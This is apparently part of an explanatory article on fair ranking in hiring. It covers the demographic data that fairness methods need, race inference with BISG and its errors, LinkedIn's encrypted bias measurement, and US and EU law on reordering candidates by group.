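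Evidence about how people perform once hired is more useful, but it covers only those who got in, and it can mislead. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine two university departments that each choose between one A and one B every year, with quality equally likely to be 1, 5, 9 or 13. One department hires the B only if that person is more than twice as good as the A, and the other only if they are more than three times as good. The B's hired by the more prejudiced department average 9, while the other department's average 10, even though the first group passed a stricter test. This is because the less prejudiced department also hires a B with quality 13 over an A with quality 5, which raises its average.

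## What demographic data do these methods need, and can it be inferred?

Nearly every fair ranking method requires data on which group each person belongs to, and most platforms lack that data for most of the people they rank. A platform can infer race or gender from names, addresses or photographs, and the results may be good enough to estimate averages for large groups. Using them to move individuals up or down a list is much riskier, because a few wrong inferences can cancel the correction or leave a group worse off than before.

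### What each method needs

The methods differ in when they need labels, and in whether they need a target share as well.

| Method | Labels for the training data | Labels for every candidate at ranking time | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved places (DetGreedy, FA\*IR) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Group exposure policies | No | Yes | No, equality or average scores set each group's exposure |
| Fair training (DELTR, Fair-PG-Rank, KSO-RED) | Yes | Only if the label is one of the model's inputs | No |
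| Fair training with a built-in optimizer (SOFaiR) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attention accounts and fair division for individuals | No | No | No |
| Measurement alone | No | No, a labelled sample or estimated totals may be enough | Only for comparison with a target |

Even the methods that rank without labels need some afterwards if anyone wants to check how the groups fared.

Unlike re-ranking, fair training produces a model that can rank people whose group is unknown, but the training data must still be labeled by group. *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2022) points out that methods that improve the scores and methods that constrain the ranking both rely on knowing people's groups.

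A target share can also depend on labels. LinkedIn takes its target from the people who match a search, so it needs labels for that whole pool. Errors in those labels change both who fills the reserved places and how many places are reserved. If the target is set by a law or a public commitment, label errors don't change the number of reserved places. A target based on qualified candidates also requires evidence of who is qualified, which is partly why Cartier van Dissel and colleagues used demographic parity for their tests.

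### Who reports their group?

The obvious way to get demographic labels is to ask people for them. LinkedIn invites its US members to give their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey, and about 6% have done so, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024).

Job applicants report more. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made through pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on online games. Of these people, 40.2% gave their race, while 52% had no gender on record. Only 0.17% chose "prefer not to say" for gender, so explicit refusals account for very little of the gap. Employers decide whether pymetrics may collect this information, and some may already have it from their own application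 forms. (The law also limits what employers may collect.)

Gaps this large limit even simple checks. Bommasani and colleagues calculated impact ratios only for positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. Their results for Black applicants cover 772 of the 1,746 positions.

Some people have good reasons not to disclose their demographic data. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for incomplete data, cites people who withhold their gender when they apply for jobs in fields dominated by the other sex, because they fear discrimination. Others consider the information irrelevant or worry about privacy. The people with the most to lose from disclosure may therefore be missing from the data that a fairness method relies on.

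People who answer demographic surveys can also differ from those who don't. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) estimated that 23% of LinkedIn's white US members and 22% of its Black US members hold senior roles. A separate LinkedIn analysis, which used only survey respondents, put the figures at 35% and 33%. Osoba, He and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the two populations studied, which suggests that respondents are considerably more senior than other members. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically. The adjusted results gave the correct direction of a bias but not a reliable estimate of its size, and each system tested would have needed its own adjustment.

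A re-ranker also needs a rule for people who don't answer the demographic question. Suppose two of the four B's in the ten-applicant example, those with 0.80 and 0.74, leave it blank, and the system counts them as A's. B's share of the pool, and therefore its target, drops from 40% to 20%. The score order already meets that target at every depth, so DetGreedy changes nothing.

Disability and sexual orientation seldom appear in the data. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) cites field experiments that point to discrimination against disabled applicants. But the self-reported details that Bommasani and colleagues summarize cover gender, race and country, not disability or sexual orientation. A surname and a postcode give almost no clue to either trait, so the usual methods of inference can't fill this gap.

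### Inferring race from a name and address

In the United States, the standard way to estimate race without asking is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Health researchers developed it to study disparities in care, and lenders and health insurers now use it to check for discrimination. It combines two public census tables, one with the racial mix of people who have each common surname and one with the number of people of each race in each area:

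P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / the sum of the same product over all races

P(area | race) is the fraction of a racial group's national population that lives in the area. For simplicity, suppose there are only two groups, and 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white. One person with that surname lives in an area that is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for Black and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white, so the probability that the person is Black is 1.2/1.9, or 63%, compared with 30% from the surname alone.

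Badrinarayanan and colleagues give a mock sample of results with six racial and ethnic categories. In it, a person named Diaz in a Californian postcode has an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being white. A person named Johnson in a Puerto Rican postcode has an 89% probability of being Hispanic, because the location outweighs the name.

The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each racial group, which isn't quite true. Among Asian Americans, for instance, people called Kim are especially likely to live in areas like Koreatown in Los Angeles. The tables LinkedIn uses date from the 2010 census, and researchers have found that the method works less well for younger people. Its categories are also broad. The version LinkedIn uses has no category for people of Middle Eastern descent, although a revised US standard, which federal agencies must adopt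 by March 2029, adds one. The method is hard to use in Europe, where countries record ethnicity differently or not at all.

BISG gives probabilities, and an analyst loses information by converting them into labels. The alternative is to count each person partly towards every group:

average for a group = the sum of P(person is in the group) × result / the sum of P(person is in the group)

Someone with a 63% probability of being Black adds 0.63 of a person to the Black average and 0.37 to the white one. This works well when names and addresses are informative, but hides differences between groups when they aren't. Suppose an employer interviews 40% of 50 A's and 20% of 50 B's, and everyone's estimated chance of being B, based on name and address, is 50%. Each person counts as half an A and half a B, so both groups appear to have an interview rate of 30%. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that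 people whose names and addresses are uninformative push measured gaps towards zero.

### What wrong labels do to a ranking

The consequences are more serious when an algorithm uses the labels to reorder people. Suppose a name-based tool mistakes the A applicant with 0.86 for a B. The pool now seems to contain five A's and five B's, so DetGreedy aims for 50% each and produces this ranking:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
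|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Inferred group | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| True group | A | B | A | A | A | B | A | B | A | B |

Only one of the top five is a B, although two are labeled B. The same five people are at the top of the score order, so re-ranking has changed nothing for an employer who interviews five. The B with a score of 0.80 would be fifth with correct labels, but is sixth and doesn't get an interview.

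A check that uses the same labels won't reveal the problem. It gives B a skew at 5 of −0.22, when the true value is still −0.69. B's average exposure has risen from 64% of A's to 81%, but mostly because the higher target moved the B applicant with a score of 0.88, who would have had an interview anyway, from fourth place to second.

The opposite mistake can harm the person mislabeled. If the tool labels the B with 0.80 as an A, B's target falls to 30% and the top five again stay the same. DetGreedy then moves the B with 0.74 up to seventh place to meet the lower target, and the B with 0.80 drops to eighth, behind a lower-scoring member of the same group.

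In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021), Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson tested DetConstSort, the LinkedIn ranking method that can handle many groups, with demographic data from five inference tools. Three of the tools infer race from a name, one infers gender from a first name, and one, DeepFace, infers both from a photograph. All the tools that infer race tended to label members of minorities as white, and DeepFace also tended to label women as men.

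They first ran simulations in which they could set the accuracy of the labels. Each simulation had three or four groups of 1,000 people with random scores, and DetConstSort chose and ranked 300 of them. The rankings generally became less fair as the labels became less accurate. When the labels were inaccurate enough, some of DetConstSort's rankings were less fair than the rankings with no correction.

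They then tested three real lists: 3,251 chess players ranked by rating, 3,308 startup founders ranked by money raised, and 1,115 equestrians ranked by rating. For each list, they compared the original order, a re-ranking that used the best labels available, and re-rankings that used inferred labels.

- **Chess players:** All the inferred labels gave much less fair results than the best available labels, and one tool's were less fair than the original order. That tool labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as white. Hispanic men ended up with a smaller share of the list than before the correction. Women also lost attention, because men mislabelled as women took some of the places meant for them.
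- **Founders:** The original order was already fairly balanced. All five people whom the tools identified as Hispanic men were in fact white or Asian. One tool failed to recognize three high-scoring Black men, so DetConstSort moved two low-scoring Black men to very high places to make up the numbers.
- **Equestrians:** The inferred labels worked fairly well on average. But most of the tools mistook Asian men for white men, who therefore remained under-represented. The exception recognized six of the seven.

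When a group is small, even a low error rate among everyone else can make many of its inferred labels wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are Hispanic, and a tool correctly labels 90% of them but also labels 3% of everyone else as Hispanic. It labels 45 Hispanic candidates correctly and about 28 others wrongly, so nearly four in ten of the people it labels Hispanic are not. A re-ranker that uses these labels to reserve places for Hispanic candidates will often give a place to someone else.

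In all of the case studies, NDCG stayed about the same whether or not the ranking had become fairer, so developers couldn't rely on it to detect a failure. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't use inferred labels for fair ranking unless the labels are extremely accurate.

It is unclear how far the result extends. In the case studies, a person's "true" race was the one that at least two of three online workers chose from a photograph, so some apparent errors may be differences of judgment. The experiments also treated each inferred label as certain and tested only one re-ranking method. A method that accounts for uncertainty in the labels might do better.

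### Allowing for doubtful labels

Two lines of work try to build such a method. Mehrotra and Celis (2021) formulated a "denoised" version of the problem and solved it with a linear programme, according to *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025). Mehrotra and Vishnoi note that earlier work of this kind chose a set of people without ordering them, and they extend the idea to a ranked list.

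Their method uses each person's probability of belonging to each group instead of assigning them to one. At every depth in the ranking, it limits the expected number of people from each group, which is the sum of the probabilities for that group among the people placed so far. If the applicant with a score of 0.86 has a 60% chance of being a B and the other labels are certain, the top five in the table above contain an expected 1.6 B's, not two.

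Because the true number will vary around the expected one, the method also has to loosen the limits. When each of two groups may have at most half the places, the rule is roughly

expected members of a group in the first k places ≤ (k/2) × (1 + 1/√k)

The looser limit is 55 people from one group in the first 100 places, which is still a useful constraint. It is between six and seven in the first ten places, and three in the first four. Mehrotra and Vishnoi proved that no algorithm can guarantee substantially tighter limits if it has only probabilities of group membership. For example, if everyone is equally likely to belong to either group, the first two people will be from the same group half the time, whichever people the algorithm chooses. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the first few places, where recruiters look most.

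In experiments, the fairest rankings this method produced were 2% to 10% fairer than those of the comparison methods, with a similar or smaller loss of quality. The experiments also confirmed the danger of giving everyone their most likely label, because standard fair ranking algorithms that used such labels on synthetic data violated the requirement of equal shares by a wide margin.

Ghosh and colleagues had already raised two objections to this approach. The first is that such a method might be fair only on average over many lists, which they consider acceptable for online dating but not for hiring. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's guarantee partly addresses this because it applies to each list with high probability, though only within the looser limits. The second is that the true error rates may be unknown. The method assumes that the probabilities are right and that errors about different people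 are unrelated. If BISG's estimates are wrong for a neighbourhood that has changed since 2010, they will be wrong in the same direction for every candidate who lives there.

### Estimating totals instead of labels

A platform that only wants to know whether its rankings are fair doesn't need anyone's label. It needs each group's share of the top places, which it can estimate even with a tool that makes many individual mistakes, as long as it knows how often the tool makes them. Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, apply this idea to rankings. The simplest version of the correction is

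estimated share = (share labelled B − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a tool correctly labels 80% of B's and wrongly labels 10% of A's as B. In a list of 100 people with ten B's, it labels eight of the B's and nine of the 90 A's as B, so a simple count gives 17%. The correction gives (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 10%, the true share.

The error rates of a tool that infers demographic groups vary from one search to another. The tool may be accurate for the population as a whole but not for nurses in Texas. Jaenich and colleagues therefore set aside a pool of people who have disclosed their group and run the recruiter's search on that pool too. They measure the error rates among the top results and use them to correct the group counts for the real list. Training the classifier is the demanding step, but it happens only once. On a test collection of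 Wikipedia articles, the method was more accurate than earlier ones, and it can handle more than two groups.

It still assumes that members of B who disclose their group resemble those who don't, at least in the features the tool uses. It also works poorly on short lists. With the error rates above, each extra person labelled B in a list of ten raises the estimate by 14 percentage points, and if the tool labels nobody as B, the formula gives an impossible estimate of −14%.

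The number of labels needed depends on what they are used for. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) simulated an audit that used census data to choose among methods for making a classifier fairer, and hid between 20% and 100% of the demographic labels from those methods. Hiding labels changed the choice in 37% of cases, while rerunning the audit with all the labels but a different random seed changed it in 54%. Partial labels may therefore be enough to train a fair model, although the reruns also drew different samples of people, which inflates the second figure. With no labels, a method that mixes data across groups became identical to the ordinary model. The audit always had complete labels for judging the results, which a real audit with missing data wouldn't have.

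### Doing without labels

Some methods claim to need no demographic data. Wang and colleagues describe several kinds, mostly for classifiers.

One kind of method looks for the people who get the worst results from a model and improves those results, regardless of the people's demographic group. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society should do the best it can for its least advantaged members. But the people with the worst results may be unusual cases that any model would get wrong, so improving their results doesn't necessarily help women or Black applicants.

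Other methods treat similar individuals alike. Examples are Biega and colleagues' method, which tracks the attention each individual receives, and Saito and Joachims' fair division method, though biased scores can undermine both.

The simplest approach, leaving a person's demographic group out of the data, often fails because other details reveal it. Fabris and colleagues note that in hiring, names and languages on a CV can reveal a migration background, and voice and appearance in a video interview can reveal gender.

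Another option is to add random changes to a ranking. *Fairness in Ranking: Robustness through Randomization without the Protected Attribute* (2024) addresses the problem that a ranking that is fair by age and sex may be unfair by a trait nobody recorded. It tested the method on rankings of 10 to 100 people and checked the results against housing type, a trait the algorithms hadn't used. The random method did well compared with DetConstSort when the known labels were noisy.

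Randomizing the order is inefficient, however, because it moves everyone, not just the people whom the ranking disadvantages. If a site showed the ten applicants in either a completely random order or score order, it would have to use the random order in 73% of searches to give B 89% of A's exposure, in proportion to average merit. The average NDCG would be 0.976. The best policy that uses the labels achieves the same exposure with an NDCG of 0.996, so randomizing without them loses about six times as much accuracy.

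### How LinkedIn measures racial bias

LinkedIn measures racial bias in its ranking system without recording anyone's race. Its responsible AI team has estimates of members' race, while a separate product team has the ranking system's scores and results. Badrinarayanan and colleagues described this design in 2024, and Osoba and colleagues reported in 2026 that it was running in production.

1. The responsible AI team calculates BISG probabilities and adds the survey answers, after randomly changing about 5% of them so that nobody can be sure what a given member said. It also lowers any probability above 82.5%, so no estimate is close to certain.
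2. Both teams encrypt the member IDs, each with its own key and then with the other's. The result is the same whichever key comes first, so the teams can match their records without either one revealing its list of members. They then delete the IDs.
3. The product team encrypts its results in a form that allows addition, and multiplication by a known number, without decryption. The responsible AI team multiplies each encrypted result by the corresponding race probabilities and adds up the products.
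4. The product team decrypts only the totals and divides them to get an average for each group.

The teams delete all individual data afterwards, and members can opt out. Osoba and colleagues report that software split between two parties to protect privacy took at least ten times as much effort to test as a comparable single-party system.

They report results for two systems. The first ranks members, and they checked it by comparing members in adjacent places. If the lower-ranked member is often the more relevant one and tends to belong to a particular group, the system is ranking that group too low. They found no significant sign of this in the top six places when they compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else. The second system recommends items to members, and its NDCG didn't differ significantly by the member's race.

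This is weak evidence that the systems are unbiased. The test flags a problem only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, but two averages can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly. The intervals also leave out error in the race estimates, and such error tends to hide differences. On synthetic data with known answers, the encrypted calculation was accurate to within 0.0003, but that test checked only the encryption and arithmetic. The test of the second system excluded some US states because of their privacy laws, and every group's NDCG was below 80% of the figure for all users, so the people tested may not be typical.

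This system couldn't re-rank anyone even if it worked perfectly. To correct the ten-applicant list, DetGreedy needs data identifying the applicant with 0.88 as a B when it fills third place. When LinkedIn's responsible AI team combines the data, the team has race probabilities without names and can't read the scores. The product team has names and scores but sees only group averages. An average showing that B gets 64% of A's exposure doesn't identify any of the four B's. LinkedIn could attach a race estimate to each candidate during a search, but it deliberately designed the system to prevent this, and Badrinarayanan and colleagues state that no member's individual estimate affects how the company's systems treat them.

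A company can still act on averages by changing the ranking for everyone. It can compare two versions of a model and release the one with the smaller gap, or find the feature that causes the gap and remove it. Meta announced a voluntary race survey of Instagram users, with similar encryption, in *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy* (2022). It also has a system that, according to Badrinarayanan and colleagues, uses BISG and privacy-protected totals to make the delivery of adverts fairer as well as to measure it. An advert appears many times, unlike a single list of applicants, so the system can use totals from earlier viewers to help decide who sees it next.

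## Does the law allow ranking by group?

In the United States and Europe, the law often allows employers to hold data on applicants' race or sex but rarely allows them to use it to change an applicant's rank. In India, public employers must hold such data and use it in ranking.

Whether a company may hold demographic data is a separate legal question from whether it may use that data to rank people. LinkedIn's system for measuring racial bias produces only group averages, so it mainly raises the first question. DetGreedy raises both, because it uses group labels to rank the B applicant, who scored 0.80, above the A applicant, who scored 0.86.

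| | May an employer hold group data? | May it use the data to reorder candidates? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes for race and sex, but it can seldom ask about disability before an offer | Generally not by race or sex, apart from a narrow exception for affirmative action |
| European Union | Sex and age on ordinary grounds, but race, religion, health and sexual orientation only under an exception | Within narrow limits, which courts have worked out mostly for sex |
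| United Kingdom | Yes, for monitoring | Only to break a tie, except in favour of disabled people |
| India, public jobs | It must | It must |

### Treatment and impact in US law

The main US statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It allows two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of one of these traits. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes more people from one group, without a good enough reason.

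The disparate impact doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose and allowed the requirements (opinion on Justia). The Supreme Court reversed because the requirements excluded Black workers at a far higher rate than white workers and the company hadn't shown that they were related to the work.

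Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991. Under the text in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, an applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant wins if the employer refuses to adopt a suitable alternative with less impact.

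Changing a ranking to avoid one kind of claim can expose the employer to the other. If the employer interviews the top five of the ten applicants in score order, the impact ratio is 0.375, and the B's have the start of an impact claim, though ten people are too few to prove much. If it re-ranks them with DetGreedy, the A who scored 0.86 has a treatment claim. Business necessity is no defence to a treatment claim, and under the statute the A only has to show that race or sex was a "motivating factor", not the only reason. It also matters little that the algorithm only orders a list, because Title VII forbids employers to classify applicants in a way that tends to deprive anyone of opportunities, and forbids employment agencies to classify or refer people by race or sex.

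Some federal courts used to make it harder for members of a majority group to prove discrimination. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said the Ohio Department of Youth Services had passed her over and then demoted her in favour of gay colleagues. The appeals court required her to show "background circumstances" suggesting the department was the unusual employer that discriminates against the majority. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement because the statute protects "any individual". The A applicant with 0.86 now faces the same burden of proof as any other applicant.

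### The ban on adjusted test scores

Congress has outlawed a practice very similar to fair re-ranking. In the 1980s, public employment offices used a federal aptitude test to decide whom to refer to employers. Many offices converted each score to a percentile within the applicant's racial or ethnic group and referred people in order of percentile. Critics called this race norming. A committee of the National Academies reviewed the system and recommended the continued use of score adjustments, possibly of this kind.

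Ranking applicants by their percentile within their own group gives each group roughly its share of the pool at every depth of the list, as DetGreedy does. Both methods put the same three A's and two B's in the top five of the ten applicants.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 ended the practice. Section 703(l) of Title VII, codified as 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), makes it unlawful, in selecting or referring candidates, to

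- adjust the scores of employment-related tests,
- use different cut-off scores, or
- "otherwise alter the results"

on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers promotion as well as hiring.

Whether it covers a re-ranked list depends mainly on two phrases. DetGreedy changes the order of candidates but not their scores. The order is the result a recruiter uses, though, and "otherwise alter the results" seems broad enough to include it. An employer could put the B with 0.80 above the A with 0.86 by adding 0.07 to the B's score or by moving the B up two places, and the effect on the A would be the same.

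"Employment related tests" leaves more room for argument, because the statute doesn't define it. The pymetrics games are tests in the ordinary sense. A search engine that estimates how well a profile matches a recruiter's query looks less like one, particularly if the people it ranks never applied. Congress also used the word "tests" here, while the neighbouring provision on disparate impact covers any "employment practice". But a model that predicts success at work from a CV serves the same purpose as a test. No court seems to have ruled on a fair ranking algorithm, so both readings remain open. Showing that a search engine isn't a test wouldn't make re-ranking lawful, because the general ban on disparate treatment covers searches too.

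Courts have been more tolerant of banding, which treats scores as equal when they are too close to distinguish. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the San Francisco police consider race as one factor in choosing among officers within a band. Another appeals court upheld banding in a Chicago firefighters' case in 2001, but Judge Richard Posner warned that bands adopted to make Black candidates' scores seem higher would be a form of race norming.

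Suppose the employer treats all scores from 0.80 to 0.89 as one band. The three A's above the band get interviews, and the two A's and two B's in it compete for the last two places. Drawing lots requires no group labels and should raise no problem under section 703(l), but it gives group B one interview on average, the same number as ranking by score. Choosing the two B's because of their group produces the same top five as DetGreedy and raises the same legal problem.

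### When may an employer correct an imbalance?

The main exception to the rule against disparate treatment comes from two Supreme Court decisions on voluntary affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), Kaiser Aluminum and its union had reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers. Only 5 of the 273 skilled craftworkers at one Louisiana plant were Black, in an area where Black people made up about 39% of the workforce. Brian Weber, a white worker, was passed over for Black colleagues with less seniority. The Court upheld the plan because it aimed to undo old patterns of segregation, did not cause any white worker to lose a job, left half the places open to white workers, and would end once the imbalance was gone. Title VII states that it does not *require* preferential treatment to correct an imbalance, and the Court inferred that Congress hadn't meant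 to forbid all voluntary preferences.

In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed an employer to promote a woman over a man who had scored higher. The employer, a county agency in California, had no women in any of its 238 skilled craft jobs. Paul Johnson scored 75 in an interview for road dispatcher and Diane Joyce scored 73, but the agency promoted Joyce. The Court accepted this because all the finalists were qualified, sex was only one of several considerations, and the agency had not reserved a fixed number of jobs for women.

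A re-ranker that runs on every search fits these decisions badly. DetGreedy counts places mechanically instead of weighing sex or race as one factor among several. It also has no end date, and a platform that applies it to every client doesn't check whether each employer has a segregated workforce. An employer could use it only for a job category with a documented imbalance and stop once the imbalance was gone. That would be closer to *Weber*, but it would still have to comply with the later ban on altering test results. The 1991 Act states that its amendments don't affect affirmative action that is "in accordance with the law", but it is debatable whether this preserves a result like Joyce's when the score comes from a test.

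*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows that a low impact ratio alone doesn't justify throwing out test results. New Haven gave firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant, and 58% of white candidates, 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates passed. The impact ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. Under the city's rules, the ten highest scorers were eligible for the vacancies, and all ten were white. The city feared a disparate-impact claim, so it threw out the results of this exam and a similar one for captain.

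The Court ruled by five votes to four that this was disparate treatment. An employer may take such a step only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. A statistical disparity alone isn't enough, because the employer would lose only if the exam was unrelated to the job or the employer had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. The majority also cited section 703(l), reasoning that if a city may not rescore an exam by race, it may not take the larger step of discarding it for the same reason.

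So an employer that finds a ratio of 0.375 can't respond by reserving places. It first has to ask whether the ranking predicts good work and whether another procedure would predict it equally well. The EEOC's Uniform Guidelines distinguish between justifying a test as a pass/fail screen and justifying it as a basis for ranking. If the employer can justify only the pass/fail use, it can stop ranking and treat everyone who passes as equal, which requires no demographic labels.

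### Age and disability

US federal law treats age and disability asymmetrically. Federal age law protects workers aged 40 and over, and in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) the Supreme Court held that it doesn't stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones. The Americans with Disabilities Act doesn't let people without disabilities sue because an employer preferred a disabled person. Section 703(l) covers neither trait. An employer whose re-ranker reserved places for disabled candidates or people over 50 would therefore face far less risk under federal law than one whose re-ranker reserved places for women, though some states protect younger workers too.

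An employer may favor disabled applicants but can seldom find out who they are, because the same Act generally forbids asking about disability before making an offer. Voluntary questions that support affirmative action are an exception.

### The federal retreat

Federal agencies have turned against disparate-impact claims since April 2025, when President Trump ordered them to stop giving such cases priority (Executive Order 14281). On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them. According to the Justice Department's summary, the office reasoned that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent, which pressured them to discriminate by race to equalize outcomes.

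The Court decided *Ricci* under Title VII alone, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that this only postponed a "war" between disparate impact and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to the Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the question of whether the two conflict is ready for today's Court. Supporters of disparate impact can answer that it mostly pushes employers to drop requirements unrelated to the job, as in *Griggs*, and that dropping them doesn't involve treating anyone differently by race.

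According to the law firm AGG's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*, the opinion changes neither Title VII nor the precedents, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims unless the courts decide otherwise. State law also allows these claims.

The EEOC has also withdrawn its support for voluntary correction. In June 2026 it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which EEOC (2026) describes as contrary to the text of Title VII and to later case law. The guidelines had told employers when they could take race or sex into account to correct an imbalance. Employers who followed them in good faith had a defence if sued, but according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), that defence is gone. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that *Weber* and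 *Johnson* still stand, because an agency can't overrule the Supreme Court. But employers who rely on those cases no longer have the EEOC's backing, and the agency may oppose them.

The government's regulatory agenda also projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines from January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Other agencies could keep applying them.

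The retreat also affects the supply of data. Title VII doesn't forbid employers to ask applicants their race or sex, and the EEOC has long required larger employers to file annual workforce counts. On July 21, 2026, it voted 2–1 to propose ending those reports and the record-keeping behind them. The majority argued, among other reasons, that the reports are unnecessary for enforcement and may be unconstitutional, according to Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*. The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, replied that employers need the data to check their own selection procedures and comply with new state laws, the law firm Seyfarth reports. The vote alone didn't end the reports. Employers may still survey their staff, and Colorado will require the same reports from July 2027 even if the federal requirement ends, according to Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind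 All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*.

Employers now face less legal risk from the federal government if they leave a skewed ranking alone, and more if they correct it by group. Only private plaintiffs and the states still put pressure on employers to correct skewed rankings.

### Group data in training only

A tester can distinguish re-ranking from methods such as Fair-PG-Rank, which need group labels only in training, by submitting the same application twice with different group labels. The trained Fair-PG-Rank model gives both copies the same score, while DetGreedy, a re-ranking method, may put them in different places.

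The argument that this is lawful starts with *Ricci* itself. The majority said that Title VII doesn't stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity regardless of race. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a federal appeals court went further and upheld a police entrance exam that had been designed using racial data. The county's experts had examined how each part of the exam affected different racial groups, and they kept only some of the parts. The court found no breach of section 703(l), because the county scored every candidate in the same way. The statute's rule on alternatives also gives employers a reason to compare models by their impact, which they can't do without group data.

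The opposing argument is that the group label still affects who loses, but does so during training. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court defined a discriminatory purpose as choosing a course "because of" its effect on a group and not merely in spite of it. A developer who trains a model with a fairness penalty chooses its weights because of their effect on groups. If the penalty is large enough, the model might learn to award points for having attended a women's college, which would act as a bonus for being a woman even though applicants' sex is not an input to the model. A vendor that retrains its model every month on recent applicants is also no longer designing a test *before* giving it.

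Courts have so far tended to accept rules that ignore group membership, even when they are meant to change the mix of groups selected. In 2023 an appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's new admissions policy, which used no racial data. The parents who sued said the school board had adopted it to change the school's racial mix. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting.

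The purpose of the penalty probably matters. If it stops a model from relying on a feature that misjudges one group, as in Singh and Joachims' simulation, the employer can argue that it makes the scores more accurate for everyone. A method like DELTR, which pushes towards equal exposure regardless of the training judgments, is harder to defend that way. Choosing the less skewed of two equally accurate models is probably safest, since it resembles the search for alternatives that the statute encourages.

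### Holding sensitive data in the European Union

European law restricts the use of some of the demographic data that ranking by group requires. Unless an exception applies, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special categories of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't special categories, so a company that balances its lists by gender needs only the legal basis required for processing any personal data.

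The rule also covers inferred data. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that data which indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name, count as sensitive. A guess at ethnicity from a surname would presumably count too. Explicit consent is one exception, but European regulators doubt that job applicants can give it freely to a prospective employer.

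The EU's AI Act of 2024 also allowed the providers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of all other AI systems. The European Commission had wanted to allow such processing where it was "necessary" rather than "strictly necessary". The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities objected, and according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the legislators kept the stricter test.

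Article 4a sets six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
2. Technical limits on re-use and strong privacy protection, such as pseudonyms, apply to the data.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
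6. Its records explain why nothing less would have worked.

These conditions suit an audit or a round of training, after which the company can delete the labels. They suit re-ranking much less well, because DetGreedy needs every candidate's label for every search, so the company never finishes the correction and can't delete the labels. The fourth condition also causes problems if an employer collects the labels and a vendor does the ranking. A company could argue that re-ranking is a way to correct bias and that it may keep the labels until the retention period ends. But it would also have to show that training a better model wouldn't have been enough.

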